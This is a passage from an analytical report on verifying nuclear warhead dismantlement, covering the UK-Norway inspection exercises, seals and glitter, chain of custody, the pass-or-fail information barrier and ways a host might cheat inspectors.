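The two teams also became friendlier during the work, as inspectors and hosts have in other exercises and in real inspections. Norway and the United Kingdom thought this could help build trust but wanted both sides to keep their professional detachment. An escort who has spent several pleasant days with an inspector, for instance, may find it awkward to insist on watching every measurement.

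### More escorts or better rehearsal

Norway and the United Kingdom suggested separating security escorts from the staff who help with the technical work. The host could divide the duties by activity, object, piece of equipment or sensitive area. An escort assigned to one container, for example, would need to learn only that container's rules and could concentrate on enforcing them.

This would probably require more staff, and where safety rules cap the number of people in a room, each extra escort takes a place an inspector could have used. The work would then take longer, and a plant in normal operation would have to accommodate the delay. Høibråten warned that inspections would significantly disrupt normal operations and that hosts should not underestimate the preparation required.

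The 2010 exercise suggests that extra escorts alone are not enough to manage inspection work. The UK-Norway Initiative reports that the British hosts deployed additional escorts inside the storage building, but the escorts found it hard to manage the agreed sealing of a container. Participants called the procedure "awkward" because nobody had designed the equipment or the escorting to make it easy. Both teams also lost sight of the seals at times between choosing and using them, although they had agreed to watch them jointly. Norway and the United Kingdom later concluded that managed access procedures must cover equipment as well as people, from the time the equipment enters a building until someone retrieves it.

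Rehearsal looks like the more useful remedy. Norway and the United Kingdom said that all staff must be well drilled however the host organises its escorts, and Cliff and colleagues proposed that hosts run through the visit themselves before the inspectors arrive. The Norwegian hosts found their dry run before the 2008 visit "indispensable". A rehearsal would show whether there were enough escorts for the planned measurements and whether everyone understood who should hold the instruments, without putting extra people in the room during the inspection. To prevent another incident like the one at the sealed door, the host would have to include employees with no part in the inspection, or at least brief them.

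### What a shroud can hide

Better staffing would not solve the problem with shrouds. Covering an object causes little difficulty if nobody needs it during the dismantlement, because the inspectors can seal the covered object before work starts and check the seal afterwards. If the seal is intact, they can be reasonably confident that nobody used the object to hide anything during the work.

The host has to cover the dismantlement tools while inspectors are in the room, because the tools' shapes can reveal the shapes of the weapon parts they hold. These covers cannot be sealed, because staff need to remove them and use the tools after the inspectors leave. The inspectors therefore have to leave unsealed covers in the room when the work they are not allowed to watch begins.

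Norway and the United Kingdom identified two things that a cheating host could keep under such a cover: a shielded radioactive source, or a shielded container for diverted material. A host with both could carry out a substitution:

1. Before the dismantlement, the inspectors check the room for radioactive material. The shielding around the hidden source keeps them from detecting it.
2. The inspectors leave, and the staff take the bomb apart. They put the real pit in the shielded container and cover it again.
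3. The staff put the hidden source in the container that is supposed to hold the pit.
4. The inspectors measure that container and detect radiation, as they expected. The real pit stays under its cover until the host can move it unseen.

The host would still need a source that could pass the inspectors' test, and enough shielding to defeat their searches of the room before and after the work. The inspectors made this harder by searching for both gamma rays and neutrons. Dense materials such as lead stop gamma rays well but neutrons poorly, so a shield against both tends to be bulky. A large covered machine might have room for one, though, and the inspectors could not look under the cover.

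Inspectors also could not count on the host to explain why it had covered something. Norway and the United Kingdom note that a host cannot always give explicit reasons for its judgements about security and proliferation. For instance, explaining that a cover hid the curve of a clamp would reveal something about the part the clamp was made to hold. An honest host and a cheating one could therefore give the same refusal. Høibråten called shrouded objects that inspectors cannot seal "a particular issue", and the two governments said only that the problem needed further thought.

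One possible response is to build a plant specifically for inspected dismantlement. The UK-Norway Initiative's *The UK* (2012) reports that participants discussed this idea at a December 2011 workshop, which brought together twelve non-nuclear-weapon states and American specialists. They recognised that existing plants had not been designed for inspections and thought a dedicated one might help. But they expected many technical problems and secrecy restrictions to remain, and judged that the cost would very probably be prohibitive. A new building could keep unrelated secrets away from inspectors, and so need fewer covers and escorts. It would still need tools that fit the warhead, and the host would have to cover those tools.

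## Following the warhead through rooms the inspectors could not enter

The Norwegian hosts kept the inspectors out of the room while staff took the Odin bomb apart. Instead, the inspectors searched the room before and after the work, and controlled everything that crossed its boundary during it. If the room held no plutonium at the start or at the end, and none had left except in the container declared to hold the pit, then all the bomb's plutonium had to be in that container, whatever the staff had done in between. Cliff and colleagues call this portal perimeter control. The host does not have to show the weapon, but the inspectors must be able to establish that a room is empty.

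The National Nuclear Security Administration (2017), the US agency responsible for the country's warheads, explains why this is hard in a report on 15 years of joint research with the United Kingdom. A radiation signal above an agreed level is good evidence that a container holds some nuclear material, but not that it holds all of it. Inspectors could check this by measuring the whole amount directly, but the technology was not fully developed. Otherwise they have to look for nuclear material everywhere else and find none, which the agency notes requires someone to define and measure "everywhere". Finding no signal does not prove that there is no material, because shielding may have blocked the signal.

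The method also follows only the nuclear material. To confirm that staff have removed the explosive, the agency suggests checking for explosive in the container that leaves with the nuclear material. None of the techniques that Norway and the United Kingdom list for the June 2009 visit could detect explosive, so the inspectors' radiation readings could have been the same if staff had put the whole physics package into the last container without taking it apart. A container too small for the package would have ruled this out.

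### From the transport container to the monitored store

According to Høibråten, the bomb went from a temporary store to a mechanical dismantlement area, where staff removed the physics package from the casing. They took the package apart in a second area, and the pit went to the monitored store. Vehicles carried the item between these places.

The inspectors first encountered the Odin inside a closed transport container. The teams measured it through the container wall with the information barrier, which showed a green light if it detected the declared radioactive material. A photograph in Mykkeltveit's report shows a host team member taking this reading while an inspector looks on. This appears to contradict Cliff and colleagues' statement that the inspectors took all the measurements themselves.

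Before any work started in the dismantlement area, the inspectors swept it with hand-held gamma and neutron monitors. They were looking for hidden nuclear material and for any other radioactive source that could distort later readings. They put seals on the inside of the area immediately afterwards, because a delay would have given someone time to bring in material.

The teams also kept only the entrances and exits that the work required. The inspectors then checked every person, tool and container going in or out, except the sealed containers declared to hold the Odin or its components. An ordinary monitor held against one of those would have given them the kind of unfiltered reading that the information barrier was meant to prevent.

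The inspectors then had to leave. Staff took the bomb out of its container, separated the physics package from the casing and, at a later stage, removed a hatch to reach the pit. After each stage, the hosts presented the item in a different sealed container. The teams used the information barrier to check that the contents still matched the declaration, and sealed that container. They checked all the other containers with ordinary monitors, and the hosts could take any that showed no radioactivity out of the facility.

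Seals could not show that the pit was still the same one when staff moved it between containers, because the staff had to open one container and fill another out of the inspectors' sight. For those steps, the inspectors relied on their control of the room and the pass-or-fail reading. A gap in either would have mattered more then than during a journey, when the item stayed in one sealed container.

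The work took several days, and each evening the hosts moved the item to an interim store, which the teams secured against tampering. When the dismantlement was finished, the inspectors swept the facility again to make sure nothing was left behind. By then the pit was in a blue barrel, and the teams measured it with both the British and the Norwegian prototypes of the information barrier. The hosts then moved it to the monitored store.

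### Two monitors and many hiding places

The inspectors used both monitors because plutonium emits gamma rays and neutrons, and a shield against both is bulky. To hide a pit, a host would need lead for the gamma rays and a material rich in hydrogen, such as water or some plastics, to slow the neutrons.

The exercise could not fully test this precaution. The cobalt-60 in the mock bomb emits no neutrons, so the neutron monitor would not have detected the mock pit even if someone had carried it past unshielded. The inspectors practised the neutron sweep and learned how long it took, but not whether it would catch a diversion.

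The building could also make a search easier or harder. Norway and the United Kingdom favoured buildings that inspectors can walk around, so that they can take readings from outside the walls as well as inside. A building with a lot of earth banked against it is harder to search because the earth could hide a cavity. This is a problem for warhead inspections, since designers often put earth around explosives buildings to contain a blast.

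Sweeping by hand was also very slow. *Documentation of the NuDiVe 2022 exercise*, by the German Federal Foreign Office and the French Ministry for Europe and Foreign Affairs, reports that the teams at Jülich later replaced the hand-held gamma search of the dismantlement room with a camera that images gamma sources. The camera covered places that were hard to reach with a hand-held detector and reduced the chance of human error.

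### Glitter, photographs and peeling seals

The inspectors used seals to show whether anyone had opened a container or a door, and tags to identify each container. The hosts supplied the seals, which were commercial products based on research done in the United States and for the IAEA. Removing a seal leaves signs of tampering, but a host with a stock of identical seals could break one, open the door and stick on a replacement.

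To prevent this, the inspectors brought glitter and glued it to each seal at their station, shortly before using the seal. The flakes settled at random, so a host who replaced the seal would also have to copy the position and angle of each flake. The inspectors photographed the pattern once the seal was in place and again when they came to check it. They compared the two photographs by "blink comparison", in which a screen switches rapidly between aligned images. If the photographs match, the image appears still, but a flake that has moved seems to jump.

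Norway and the United Kingdom found blink comparison very effective, but participants disagreed about how far to rely on a person's judgement of the images. The two governments suggested automating the comparison. Whether a person or a computer compares the photographs, they have to line up. American and British teams had reached a similar conclusion in 2008, when they practised following two warheads through dismantlement at AWE's Burghfield plant. The National Nuclear Security Administration reports that the exercise showed the benefit of standard tools for aligning the original and later images of a seal.

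The seals also had more ordinary problems that the glitter did not solve. Some began to peel off the painted walls. The inspectors could stick a seal almost anywhere, but they struggled to photograph the glitter in awkward positions. They found vehicles almost impossible to seal to their satisfaction. They also needed so many seals that putting them up and checking them took a long time.

These problems were tolerable for a visit of a few days. But Norway and the United Kingdom point out that over a longer period, a host with a state's resources could find and exploit any weakness in the seals. So inspectors cannot assume that a seal that survived one week in June would protect a store for a year.

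Because the hosts supplied the seals, the inspectors also needed some assurance that nobody had weakened them beforehand. Mykkeltveit describes a method the teams tried in December 2010. The inspectors picked two sets at random from a selection the hosts had brought, then took one away and tested it to destruction. The hosts carried the other set in a clear plastic bag while the inspectors kept it in view. The hosts could not know which seals the inspectors would test, so tampering with even a few would have been risky. But the method fails if anyone can swap the second set before use, and someone could have done so when both teams lost sight of it.

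Cliff and colleagues suggest using tamper-indicating enclosures, which are boxes or larger structures that show signs of interference, so that inspectors would not have to seal every part of an ordinary building. American and British teams tried a version of this in November 2011, when they took apart a realistic mock weapon containing real nuclear material and imitation explosive. They surrounded the work with a "Room-within-a-Room" that had cameras, tamper-indicating panels, seals and radiation detectors at the entrances.

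An enclosure like this makes searching "everywhere" for material more manageable, because its panels are easier to examine than the walls of an old building. But the United States and the United Kingdom could exchange classified information under their 1958 defence agreement, whereas inspectors from a country like Luvania might not be allowed to put cameras and detectors so close to the work.

### The disturbed seal

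In June 2009, an unbriefed employee pulled on a sealed door. The inspectors could not tell from the seal alone whether someone had carried out the pit, someone had leaned on the door, or the adhesive had failed. Without other evidence, they would have had to search the area again, perhaps stop the work, and ask the hosts for an explanation they could not check.

The notional camera footage, which the players treated as real, gave them an explanation that did not depend on the hosts' word.

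The incident shows why the British team had insisted during the 2008 negotiations on two safeguards at every point. Seals work continuously and in the dark but don't record what happened, which a camera can do within its field of view. Using both can help inspectors catch a cheat or clear an honest host of suspicion. Clearing the host would matter often if seals kept peeling off by themselves, because inspectors who saw many harmless failures might start to dismiss real tampering.

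But the footage was imaginary, so the exercise could not show whether a real camera would have pointed at the right door or whether anyone had altered the recording. The hosts allowed cameras only where they would not reveal anything sensitive, such as on ceilings and on exits that nobody was supposed to use during the dismantlement. This mostly ruled out the places where a camera would have been most informative.

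Two checks are also much less useful if the same trick defeats both. Suppose seal inspections and cameras would each miss a diversion three times in ten. Both would miss it only nine times in a hundred if their failures are unrelated, but could both miss it three times in ten if the host can disable them in the same way. In June 2009 the hosts supplied both the monitors and the seals, and the glitter was one of the few safeguards the inspectors had brought themselves.

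Cliff and colleagues use results from the American test of 1967 to argue for accepting imperfect checks. Inspectors in that test detected altered equipment only 4 per cent of the time, but its final report judged even this enough to deter cheating. If a host cheats 20 times and each attempt has a separate 4 per cent chance of discovery, the chance that inspectors catch at least one is 1 − 0.96²⁰, or about 56 per cent. The same calculation gives about 34 per cent for Torland's ten Odin bombs and 4 per cent for the single bomb that Luvania followed. It also assumes that each attempt carries its own chance of discovery, but a host with a method the inspectors cannot detect could use it on every bomb.

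The inspectors thought they had rushed. They told Norway and the United Kingdom that they should have studied the area and worked out how someone might cheat before choosing where to put seals and monitors. Floor plans would not have been enough, because they rarely show a building in sufficient detail in three dimensions. A plan may omit a high duct or a gap above a ceiling that someone could use to move a pit.

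### Why custody began too late

Even a perfect chain of custody cannot correct a mistake about what the object was at the start. If Torland had delivered a convincing fake, the inspectors could have tracked it without error all the way to the monitored store.

In the June 2009 exercise, the chain of custody began when the bomb entered the dismantlement facility. Several inspectors thought this was "too late" to help them confirm that the item was the declared warhead, and asked for more documents about its history. Cliff and colleagues report that the 1997 US Department of Energy study had also favoured starting as early as possible, perhaps at the sites where the armed forces store or deploy warheads. There, inspectors could watch staff remove a warhead from its missile or other delivery vehicle, and then tag and seal its container.

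Starting there helps because a warhead's surroundings provide evidence about whether it is real. A state that relies on its deployed weapons would take a military risk by putting fakes on its missiles to deceive inspectors, but it takes no such risk by delivering a fake to a dismantlement plant. The argument is weaker for a warhead from a reserve store, and weaker still if the host knows well in advance which missile the inspectors will visit. Inspectors could reduce that problem by choosing the missile themselves at short notice.

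An earlier start would also mean relying more on the parts of the system that worked least well. The warhead would have to travel further, in vehicles that the inspectors could not seal satisfactorily, and might spend weeks or months under seals they trusted only for short periods. The container's own seals would then have to provide most of the protection. The hosts in the 2010 exercise refused to discuss transport timetables or reveal where the long-term store was. A real government would probably be more guarded about a missile base, because the details could help an attacker.

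The inspectors could compensate by staying with the warhead. The 1997 study found that a permanent inspector presence gave the highest confidence in the number of warheads dismantled, but this would be expensive for the inspectors and disruptive for the host. It would also require careful handovers, a point the National Nuclear Security Administration raised after the two-week exercise at Burghfield in 2008, where monitoring teams worked in shifts and each had to pass on what it knew to the next.

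Later exercises moved closer to these conditions. In 2015 the United States, the United Kingdom, Norway and Sweden formed the Quad Nuclear Verification Partnership. ExchangeMonitor's *NNSA Touts Role in Multilateral Nonproliferation Program* (2017) reports that the four countries held the LETTERPRESS exercise at RAF Honington, a former British weapons base and the kind of site where an earlier chain of custody might begin. Norway's radiation and nuclear safety authority, DSA (2024), describes another exercise at a disused facility at Sandia National Laboratories in New Mexico. About 40 participants tested how continuous monitoring could show that a site was not secretly producing or maintaining weapons, whereas earlier exercises had concentrated on individual inspections.

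## The information barrier, which reports only pass or fail

In the June 2009 exercise, the chain of custody relied four times on the information barrier, which British and Norwegian scientists had been designing together since 2007. Physicists already knew how to detect plutonium, but it was harder to build one instrument that inspectors would trust and a host would allow near a warhead.

### How gamma rays identify plutonium

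Plutonium comes in several isotopes, versions of the element whose atoms have different weights. All of them are radioactive, and their atoms sometimes give off a gamma ray when they decay. Each isotope emits gamma rays only at its own fixed energies. A detector that counts the gamma rays at each energy produces a graph, called a spectrum, with peaks at those energies. Plutonium-239, for example, has a peak at about 646 kiloelectronvolts (keV, a unit of energy), and plutonium-240 has one at about 642 keV. The positions of the peaks identify the isotopes, and their sizes help to show how much of each is present.

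Two peaks so close together will merge unless the detector measures energy very finely. The UK–Norway instrument uses germanium, which produces peaks only one or two keV wide in this range. A cheaper sodium iodide detector would produce peaks tens of keV wide, so these two would be indistinguishable.

The proportion of the two isotopes distinguishes plutonium made for weapons from most other plutonium. Reactors make plutonium-239 from uranium, and the longer the fuel stays in the reactor, the more of the plutonium-239 turns into plutonium-240. Weapon designers want little plutonium-240 because it gives off stray neutrons that can start the chain reaction too early. Weapons-grade plutonium usually contains less than 7 per cent plutonium-240, while plutonium from the spent fuel of power stations usually contains about 20 per cent or more.

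A ratio is also easier to measure through a closed container than an amount. The number of counts in a peak is

counts = atoms × emission rate per atom × fraction detected × time.

The emission rate comes from published nuclear data. The fraction detected depends on the distance, the container wall and everything else in the way, which the inspectors may not know. But 642 and 646 keV are so close that the wall stops nearly the same share of both. Dividing one peak by the other therefore cancels the unknown fraction, along with the time:

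(plutonium-240 atoms ÷ plutonium-239 atoms) ≈ (counts at 642 ÷ counts at 646) × (emission rate of 239 ÷ emission rate of 240).

Atom for atom, plutonium-240 emits about three times as many gamma rays at 642 keV as plutonium-239 does at 646 keV. If the 642 keV peak is 18 per cent as large as the 646 keV peak, the ratio of plutonium-240 to plutonium-239 is about 0.06. But americium-241, which builds up as plutonium ages, emits gamma rays at almost the same energy as plutonium-240, so the software has to work out how much of that peak comes from americium.

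### Why the exact mixture may be secret

Norway and the United Kingdom wrote in 2015 that a host may regard the exact isotopic composition of its warheads as sensitive. They did not say why, but the American reading of a Soviet warhead in 1989 shows how much a spectrum can reveal. According to Cliff and colleagues, the scientists found the expected peaks of uranium-235 and plutonium-239, and could also tell that the uranium was highly enriched. From traces of uranium-232, they could tell that it had come from reprocessed reactor fuel, which revealed something about how the Soviet Union had produced its bomb material.

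Most analysts agree that this single measurement did not reveal the weapon's design. Thomas Cochran, who led the American team, suggested that the scientists took only one reading because a series at different distances might have shown where the weapon's two stages were and how far apart. British scientists who measured their own warheads found that they could sometimes estimate the mass of the nuclear material and part of its arrangement. A host therefore has reason to withhold the whole spectrum, even if it is willing to reveal the ratio.

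The UK–Norway barrier checks whether the ratio of plutonium-239 to plutonium-240 is above a threshold that both sides agree on beforehand. The partners defined "weapons grade" as plutonium with more than a set fraction of plutonium-239. If the threshold ratio is 10, items with ratios of 12.5 and 25 both pass, and the inspectors cannot tell which they have measured.

This protection depends on using one threshold. If inspectors could measure an item against 0.10, then 0.08, then 0.06, they would soon narrow down its composition. The host therefore has to control how many different questions inspectors may ask, as well as what each answer contains.

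### From the detector to the light

Norway and the United Kingdom described two main parts in 2010, a germanium detector and an electronic unit. A measurement goes through five steps:

1. The detector turns each gamma ray into an electrical pulse, whose size depends on the gamma ray's energy.
2. The electronic unit records the energies.
3. Its software checks whether they match the declared material. The 2009 version looked for cobalt-60, and the later version looks for plutonium and compares the ratio with the threshold.
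4. The unit shows a green light if it finds the declared material, or a red light if the material is missing or there is too little of it.
5. The unit immediately deletes everything it has collected.

Nobody can get anything except the pass or fail result out of the unit. Deleting the reading protects the host if someone later takes the unit away or breaks into it, but it also destroys the evidence that the two sides would need to settle a dispute. A red light could mean that the host has swapped the pit, that the plutonium is close to the threshold, or that a component has failed. The teams could try again or fetch another unit, but they could not examine the first reading to find the cause. They would have to agree before the inspection how many repeats to allow and what the inspectors may conclude if the results differ.

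The host's declaration also limits what the barrier can check. The UK-Norway Initiative quotes Torland's description of the Odin as "a plutonium-based atomic bomb", with no mass given. Without any indication of mass, the designers had no basis for setting a mass threshold. A ratio does not indicate mass, because a small piece of plutonium has the same ratio as a large one of the same composition. The barrier from the earlier Trilateral Initiative checked the presence of nuclear material, its isotopic composition and whether its mass reached a threshold. Cliff and colleagues thought this gave more confidence than the British and Norwegian instrument of 2009, which checked only presence.

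### Tests with cobalt and then with plutonium

The partners built two prototypes from the joint design. AWE made one in the United Kingdom, and the Institute for Energy Technology and the Norwegian Defence Research Establishment made the other in Norway. Both went through an agreed test programme before the June 2009 visit. During the visit the teams used the system at four points, and each time it confirmed that the cobalt standing in for plutonium was present.

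These results are little evidence of how well the barrier would catch a cheat. Cobalt-60 has two strong peaks, at about 1,173 and 1,332 keV, which are far apart and easy to recognise. The inspectors also used the barrier only on containers that were supposed to hold the Odin or its parts, so a faulty unit that always showed green would have given the same four results. The earlier test programme may well have ruled out such a fault, but the inspection could not. Inspectors could check for it by also measuring an empty container, which should turn the light red.

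By 2015 the partners had developed the system to detect plutonium and fully analyse its composition. In autumn 2012 they used it at a licensed nuclear site at Dounreay in Scotland to measure plutonium samples, each weighing hundreds of grams, with a range of isotopic ratios. Inspectors from Euratom, the European nuclear safeguards authority, were present. The partners then modified the barrier to make its results more accurate, and in 2014 they tested the improved analysis on internationally recognised reference samples.

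Reference samples have a known composition, so testers can tell whether the system shows the right light. But they are much easier to measure than a weapon, whose pit may weigh several kilograms and sit behind explosive and other materials that absorb gamma rays. Norway and the United Kingdom claimed only that the system could confirm weapons-grade plutonium "in a laboratory environment". They called it a research tool and warned that several factors would make it difficult to use in a real inspection.

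The partners used the results to evaluate how often the barrier would wrongly pass or fail an item in the laboratory, but their 2015 paper does not give the rates. They promised a series of detailed technical reports later that year. Norwegian researchers were still examining the method in 2019. In *Investigating the method of UK*, Reistad, Syed and colleagues (2019) describe a system that automatically checks two attributes, the presence of plutonium-239 and its ratio to plutonium-240, and say that a detailed algorithm has been published. Publishing the algorithm lets scientists outside the two governments look for mistakes in it, which partly addresses the Norwegian study group's concern that outsiders would distrust equipment developed in secret.

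### How often the light would be wrong

An example with invented figures shows what the missing error rates would mean for an inspection. Suppose an item passes if its measured ratio of plutonium-240 to plutonium-239 is below 0.10. Suppose also that the readings follow a bell curve around the true value with a standard deviation of 0.02, so about two-thirds fall within 0.02 of it.

A genuine item at 0.06 is two standard deviations below the threshold, so it wrongly fails about 2 per cent of the time. An item at 0.12, which should fail, is only one standard deviation above the threshold and wrongly passes about 16 per cent of the time. Counting for longer would reduce the scatter, but halving it takes four times as long because random counting errors shrink with the square root of the number of gamma rays counted.

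| True ratio | Correct result | Chance of a green light, error 0.02 | Chance of a green light, error 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.06 | Green | 98% | Over 99.9% |
| 0.09 | Green | 69% | 84% |
| 0.12 | Red | 16% | 2% |
| 0.16 | Red | 0.1% | Almost zero |

Quadrupling the counting time could be a lot to ask of a host that allows inspectors into a building for only 75 minutes, as the British hosts did in 2010. Longer counting also doesn't correct an error that affects every reading in the same way, such as a poor correction for americium.

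A 2 per cent error rate adds up over a whole disarmament programme. If the teams measured a genuine Odin four times, as in June 2009, the chance of at least one false red light would be about 9 per cent. Over all ten of Torland's bombs it would be about 60 per cent, assuming that the errors are independent. An honest host would therefore probably get a false red light sooner or later. The two governments would need a calm procedure for dealing with it, but each retry they allow would also give a host that has swapped the material another chance to pass.

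Laboratory testers know an item's composition and measure how often the light is correct, whereas inspectors have to infer the composition from the light. In the example, a green light is about six times as likely from an item at 0.06 as from one at 0.12. Inspectors who had thought the two equally likely would, after a green light, put the chance that the item is genuine at about 86 per cent. But a host could choose a substitute at 0.11, which would pass 31 per cent of the time, or use spare weapons-grade plutonium, if it had any, and pass as often as with a real pit. The barrier would be working correctly in that second case, but the inspectors would still have the initialisation problem, which is the difficulty of proving that the item first presented is what the host says it is. Norway and the United Kingdom considered interpreting results from unknown items a more important use of the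 plutonium tests than measuring the error rates.

Repeated measurements would also reveal information that the threshold was meant to hide. If inspectors saw the same item measured 100 times and counted two red lights, anyone who knew the instrument's error could work out that the true ratio was about 0.06. A host could avoid this by limiting the number of readings, or by having the instrument combine many readings internally and show only one light.

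### Making one instrument that both sides could trust

Inspectors need assurance that the equipment gives true results (authentication), and the host needs assurance that it is safe to use around a weapon and leaks nothing (certification). Either side could get the assurance it needs by building the equipment itself and keeping it under guard, but then the other side would have no reason to accept it. In the June 2009 exercise, the teams only pretended to carry out both checks.

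Cliff and colleagues report that nuclear-weapon states have tended to insist on manufacturing any equipment that inspectors use to authenticate their warheads. The Norwegian study group that reviewed earlier British research in 2006 and 2007 asked whether countries without nuclear weapons could help manufacture it. The group also argued that people would accept equipment more readily if it was simple and familiar, could not reveal classified information, and only recorded the radiation an item already gives off instead of irradiating it. Inspectors should be free to take the equipment apart and work out how it works.

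The British and Norwegian designers followed much of this advice. They used standard commercial electronic parts and avoided unnecessarily complicated calculations. They also kept the unit light, fairly cheap and battery-powered, so that the teams could carry it into the field. Battery power also improves security, because removing the mains cable leaves one less connection through which someone could send a signal.

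The designers also divided the electronics into modules. Before a measurement, inspectors could ask the host to replace any module and then examine the one removed. Afterwards, they could examine every module except the one that processes the data. The host has to keep that module because it has handled the warhead's spectrum, and the two sides may not want to rely on deletion of the data alone. But a cheat would most want to alter that same module, because it controls which light comes on. Inspectors therefore have to check it before use, or examine an identical copy.

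Joint design helps because each side can understand why every part is there. Norway and the United Kingdom recommended a thorough specification covering the data the instrument collects, the analysis, and all the hardware and software. A country without nuclear weapons can contribute without learning anything about a warhead, because circuits and code for checking a ratio are not weapon secrets. But agreeing on a design does not show that a particular unit matches it, or that nobody has changed the unit since the last check. The two governments described authenticating equipment and then keeping it in custody as "elaborate and time-consuming processes".

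They also warned that the risks depend on the inspection procedure, so engineers cannot finish the authentication plan until the procedure exists. For example, a unit left overnight in a host's storeroom needs protection that it would not need if both teams carried it in that morning and stayed with it.

### Two versions of the same program

The partners wrote the software twice to find out which version would be easier to authenticate. They wrote one version in Ada, a high-level language that a trained reader can follow fairly easily, and used a program called a compiler to translate it into the binary code that the instrument runs. They wrote the other in assembly code, which is much closer to the processor's instructions, and translated it with a simpler program, an assembler.

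Inspectors can read the Ada version more easily, but they also have to trust the compiler, a large program that could introduce an error or a deliberate change during translation. With assembly code, they can compare the source almost line by line with the binary, but the source is longer and harder to read, so they might overlook a malicious instruction in it. The 2015 paper does not say which approach the partners found easier to authenticate.

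Inspectors can also check the two versions against each other by running both on the same recorded spectra. If the lights differ, something is wrong with at least one version. But both perform the same mathematical analysis, so the comparison would not reveal a mistake in the mathematics.

Evans (2015) presented the problem in *Software Development and Authentication for Arms Control Information Barriers* at a conference on formal methods, the branch of computer science that seeks to prove mathematically that programs meet their specifications. Such a proof is realistic for a program as small as an information barrier's. It could show that, whatever the spectrum, the program never gives a green light when the calculated ratio is on the wrong side of the threshold. But the proof would apply only to the program analysed. Inspectors would still need to know that the unit beside the warhead contained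 that program and that its processor carried out the instructions correctly.

### Choosing units at random

Cliff and colleagues considered random selection the most workable solution. The host makes several identical units, and the inspectors take some away while both sides keep the rest under seal. The host can be confident that the unit near its warhead contains no hidden recorder, because the host made it. The inspectors can examine the units they took as destructively as they like in their own laboratory. The UK–Norway barrier's designers had this method in mind.

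A second invented example shows how much protection this gives. The host builds ten units and rigs five of them to show a false green light. The inspectors pick three at random, one to use and two to dismantle. If dismantling always reveals rigging, the chance that both dismantled units are unrigged is 5/10 × 4/9, or 22 per cent, so the inspectors catch the host 78 per cent of the time. The host succeeds only if both dismantled units are unrigged and the one in use is rigged, which has a probability of 5/10 × 4/9 × 5/8, or 14 per cent. In the remaining 8 per cent of cases, the inspectors miss the rigging but happen to use an unrigged unit.

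The host can improve its chances by rigging fewer units:

| Rigged units out of ten | Inspectors catch the host | Rigged unit goes into use undetected | Honest unit goes into use, rigging undetected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 10% | 70% |
| 3 | 53% | 17.5% | 29% |
| 5 | 78% | 14% | 8% |
| 10 | 100% | 0% | 0% |

The host has its best chance of success if it rigs three units, though the inspectors would catch it about half the time. A more cautious host would rig only one. It would succeed one time in ten, however many of the other units the inspectors dismantled, because success depends only on whether they happen to choose the rigged unit for use. To reduce that chance, the inspectors would have to ask for more units to choose from, and with 20 it would fall to 5 per cent. Cliff and colleagues point out that this gives both sides a reason to keep each unit cheap.

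According to the UK-Norway Initiative, the December 2010 trial of random selection, which used adhesive seals, gave both parties some confidence in the equipment. But both sides lost sight of the chosen seals before use, so someone could have swapped them. The percentages in the table would not apply after a swap, because the inspectors would be using equipment that was never in the draw.

An information barrier would be harder to watch than a seal because it has more parts, takes longer to set up and might stay in the building for several days. The teams would need to seal the chosen unit in a container as soon as the inspectors picked it, and check the container again just before the measurement.

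### The doctored laboratories of 1967

The random-selection example assumed that inspectors always recognise a rigged unit when they dismantle it. Field Test 34, the American exercise of 1967, gives reason to doubt this. Besides presenting fake weapons, the organisers secretly interfered with the laboratory analysis of the plutonium and uranium from the weapons. In the uranium tests, they wanted the inspectors to believe that the United States was giving up more bomb material than it was.

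At one plant, staff remotely adjusted a mass spectrometer, an instrument that sorts atoms by weight, so that it showed 2 per cent more uranium-235 than a sample contained. Elsewhere they substituted material, altered the weighing balance and fitted modified filaments that changed the plutonium isotope readings. Someone who rigged the UK–Norway barrier to cheat would likewise want to falsify its isotope measurements.

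| Laboratory exercise | Attempts to deceive | Detected |
|---|---|---|
| Plutonium analysis, military inspectors | 48 | 3 |
| Uranium analysis, military inspectors | 32 | 0 |
| Special uranium exercise, selected military inspectors | 95 | 4 |
| Special uranium exercise, professional laboratory scientists | 12 | 0 |
| Total | 187 | 7 |

Seven out of 187 is just under 4 per cent, the rate used to calculate the 56 per cent figure for 20 independent attempts. But most of the seven detections resulted from equipment malfunctions or mistakes by laboratory staff, so the rate partly reflects how poorly the hosts carried out the deceptions. The deceptions also became more effective as the test went on. A state that practised first might do better than the hosts of 1967, whose methods the final report described as relatively unsophisticated.

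The professional scientists found none of the 12 deceptions they faced. With a 4 per cent chance of finding each one, they would miss all 12 about six times out of ten, so the result does not show that they were worse than the soldiers. It does suggest that expertise alone did not help much. They had also carried out all the work themselves, including operating the instruments, and that did not protect them either. The test report concluded that inspectors should have complete control over the equipment and materials used for the analysis, preferably in their own laboratories.

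No host is likely to agree to that for an instrument that measures a warhead. Random selection offers a compromise in which the inspectors take some units away and the host keeps control of the one used near the weapon. Its benefit depends on how well the inspectors can find a hidden change. In the example with five rigged units out of ten, if dismantling a rigged unit revealed the change only 4 per cent of the time, the inspectors would catch the host 4 per cent of the time instead of 78. The chance that a rigged unit went into use undetected would rise from 14 to 48 per cent. Inspectors with a complete design, weeks of time and their own laboratory should do much better than people using doctored equipment in someone else's. How much better is unknown, since the British and Norwegian teams did not try to get rigged units past each other.

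The barrier also gives inspectors fewer clues during a measurement. In 1967 they could see numbers, and an odd one might have made them suspicious. An inspector who sees only a green light has nothing to compare it with.

### The link between the detector and the barrier

Cliff and colleagues raised another objection in 2010. The UK–Norway project had concentrated on the electronic unit and had not addressed its link to the detector. The detector receives the warhead's full spectrum, and someone could copy or alter the signal before it reached the software that protects it.

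The cable that carries the signal to the electronic unit is a risk to both sides. The host could lose its secrets if an inspector's hidden device copied the signal. The inspectors could be deceived if the host fed in a recording of genuine plutonium, because a unit that had not been tampered with would analyse the false signal correctly and show a green light. Either could happen even if both versions of the software and every module the inspectors had dismantled were perfect. A pass-or-fail check on an AI training run would have the same weakness wherever its data came in.

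Norway and the United Kingdom reported in 2015 that the later version of the barrier still used an external detector connected to the unit. They said that ensuring all data from equipment are genuine is central to confidence in the technical side of verification, and that this is a complex problem.

As a precaution, the teams could seal the detector, cable and electronic unit in one case and include the whole assembly in the random selection. This would be expensive, because germanium detectors cost far more than ordinary electronics and have to be kept very cold. The teams could also test the complete system immediately before and after each measurement, once with a known plutonium sample and once with nothing in front of it. A recording that always produced a green light would fail the empty test. A host that could switch the recording on and off from a distance would pass both tests, and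 the staff who adjusted the mass spectrometer in 1967 had already shown that they could interfere with an instrument remotely. To prevent this, the inspectors would have to mix the test samples with the real item in an order the host did not know. But someone from the host's side has to put the warhead in front of the detector, and would know when it was there.

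## IPNDV and the Jülich exercises

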